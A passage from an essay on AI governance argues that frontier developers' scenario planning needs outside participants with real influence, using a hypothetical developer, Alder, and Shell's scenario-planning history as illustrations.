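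According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies. He also responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. This falls far short of an enforceable agreement, but it is a small example of one company's openness making it easier for another to follow.

### Who else should be in the room

A developer benefits when certain futures look inevitable. If superintelligence seems bound to arrive soon whatever anyone does, investors have a reason to hurry, governments have less reason to forbid it, and employees can feel less responsible for building it. This can affect a planning exercise even when everyone involved is honest. In Alder's three scenarios, the jump came early, late or never. None of them had Alder deciding that it shouldn't train the model, and all five people who could have suggested that scenario had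 jobs that depended on training it.

Outsiders can suggest what insiders leave out. Wack liked to bring in what he called "remarkable people", whom Chermack and colleagues describe as people who think outside the norm, frame situations differently, sense change, and are considered worth listening to. An AI developer should include some people who would suffer if its plan failed. For instance, Alder's team assumed that a software flaw was no longer a danger once a maintainer had fixed it. A hospital's computer manager could have told them that hospitals may take months to install the fix.

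Outsiders need confidential information to be useful, but the developer decides what they may see and publish. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Consultants who hope for another invitation may soften their criticism. Campaigners, officials and researchers also have futures they want to present as inevitable, so the developer needs more than one outsider.

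Another risk is that the developer will invite outsiders mainly to win them over, as Shell's planners hoped to do with people living near its large projects. People can feel involved without having the power to stop a refinery. Before inviting anyone, Alder should write down which decisions the outsiders could change and name a manager who has to answer their objections in writing before the training run starts. It should also let the outsiders add at least one scenario that management can't remove.
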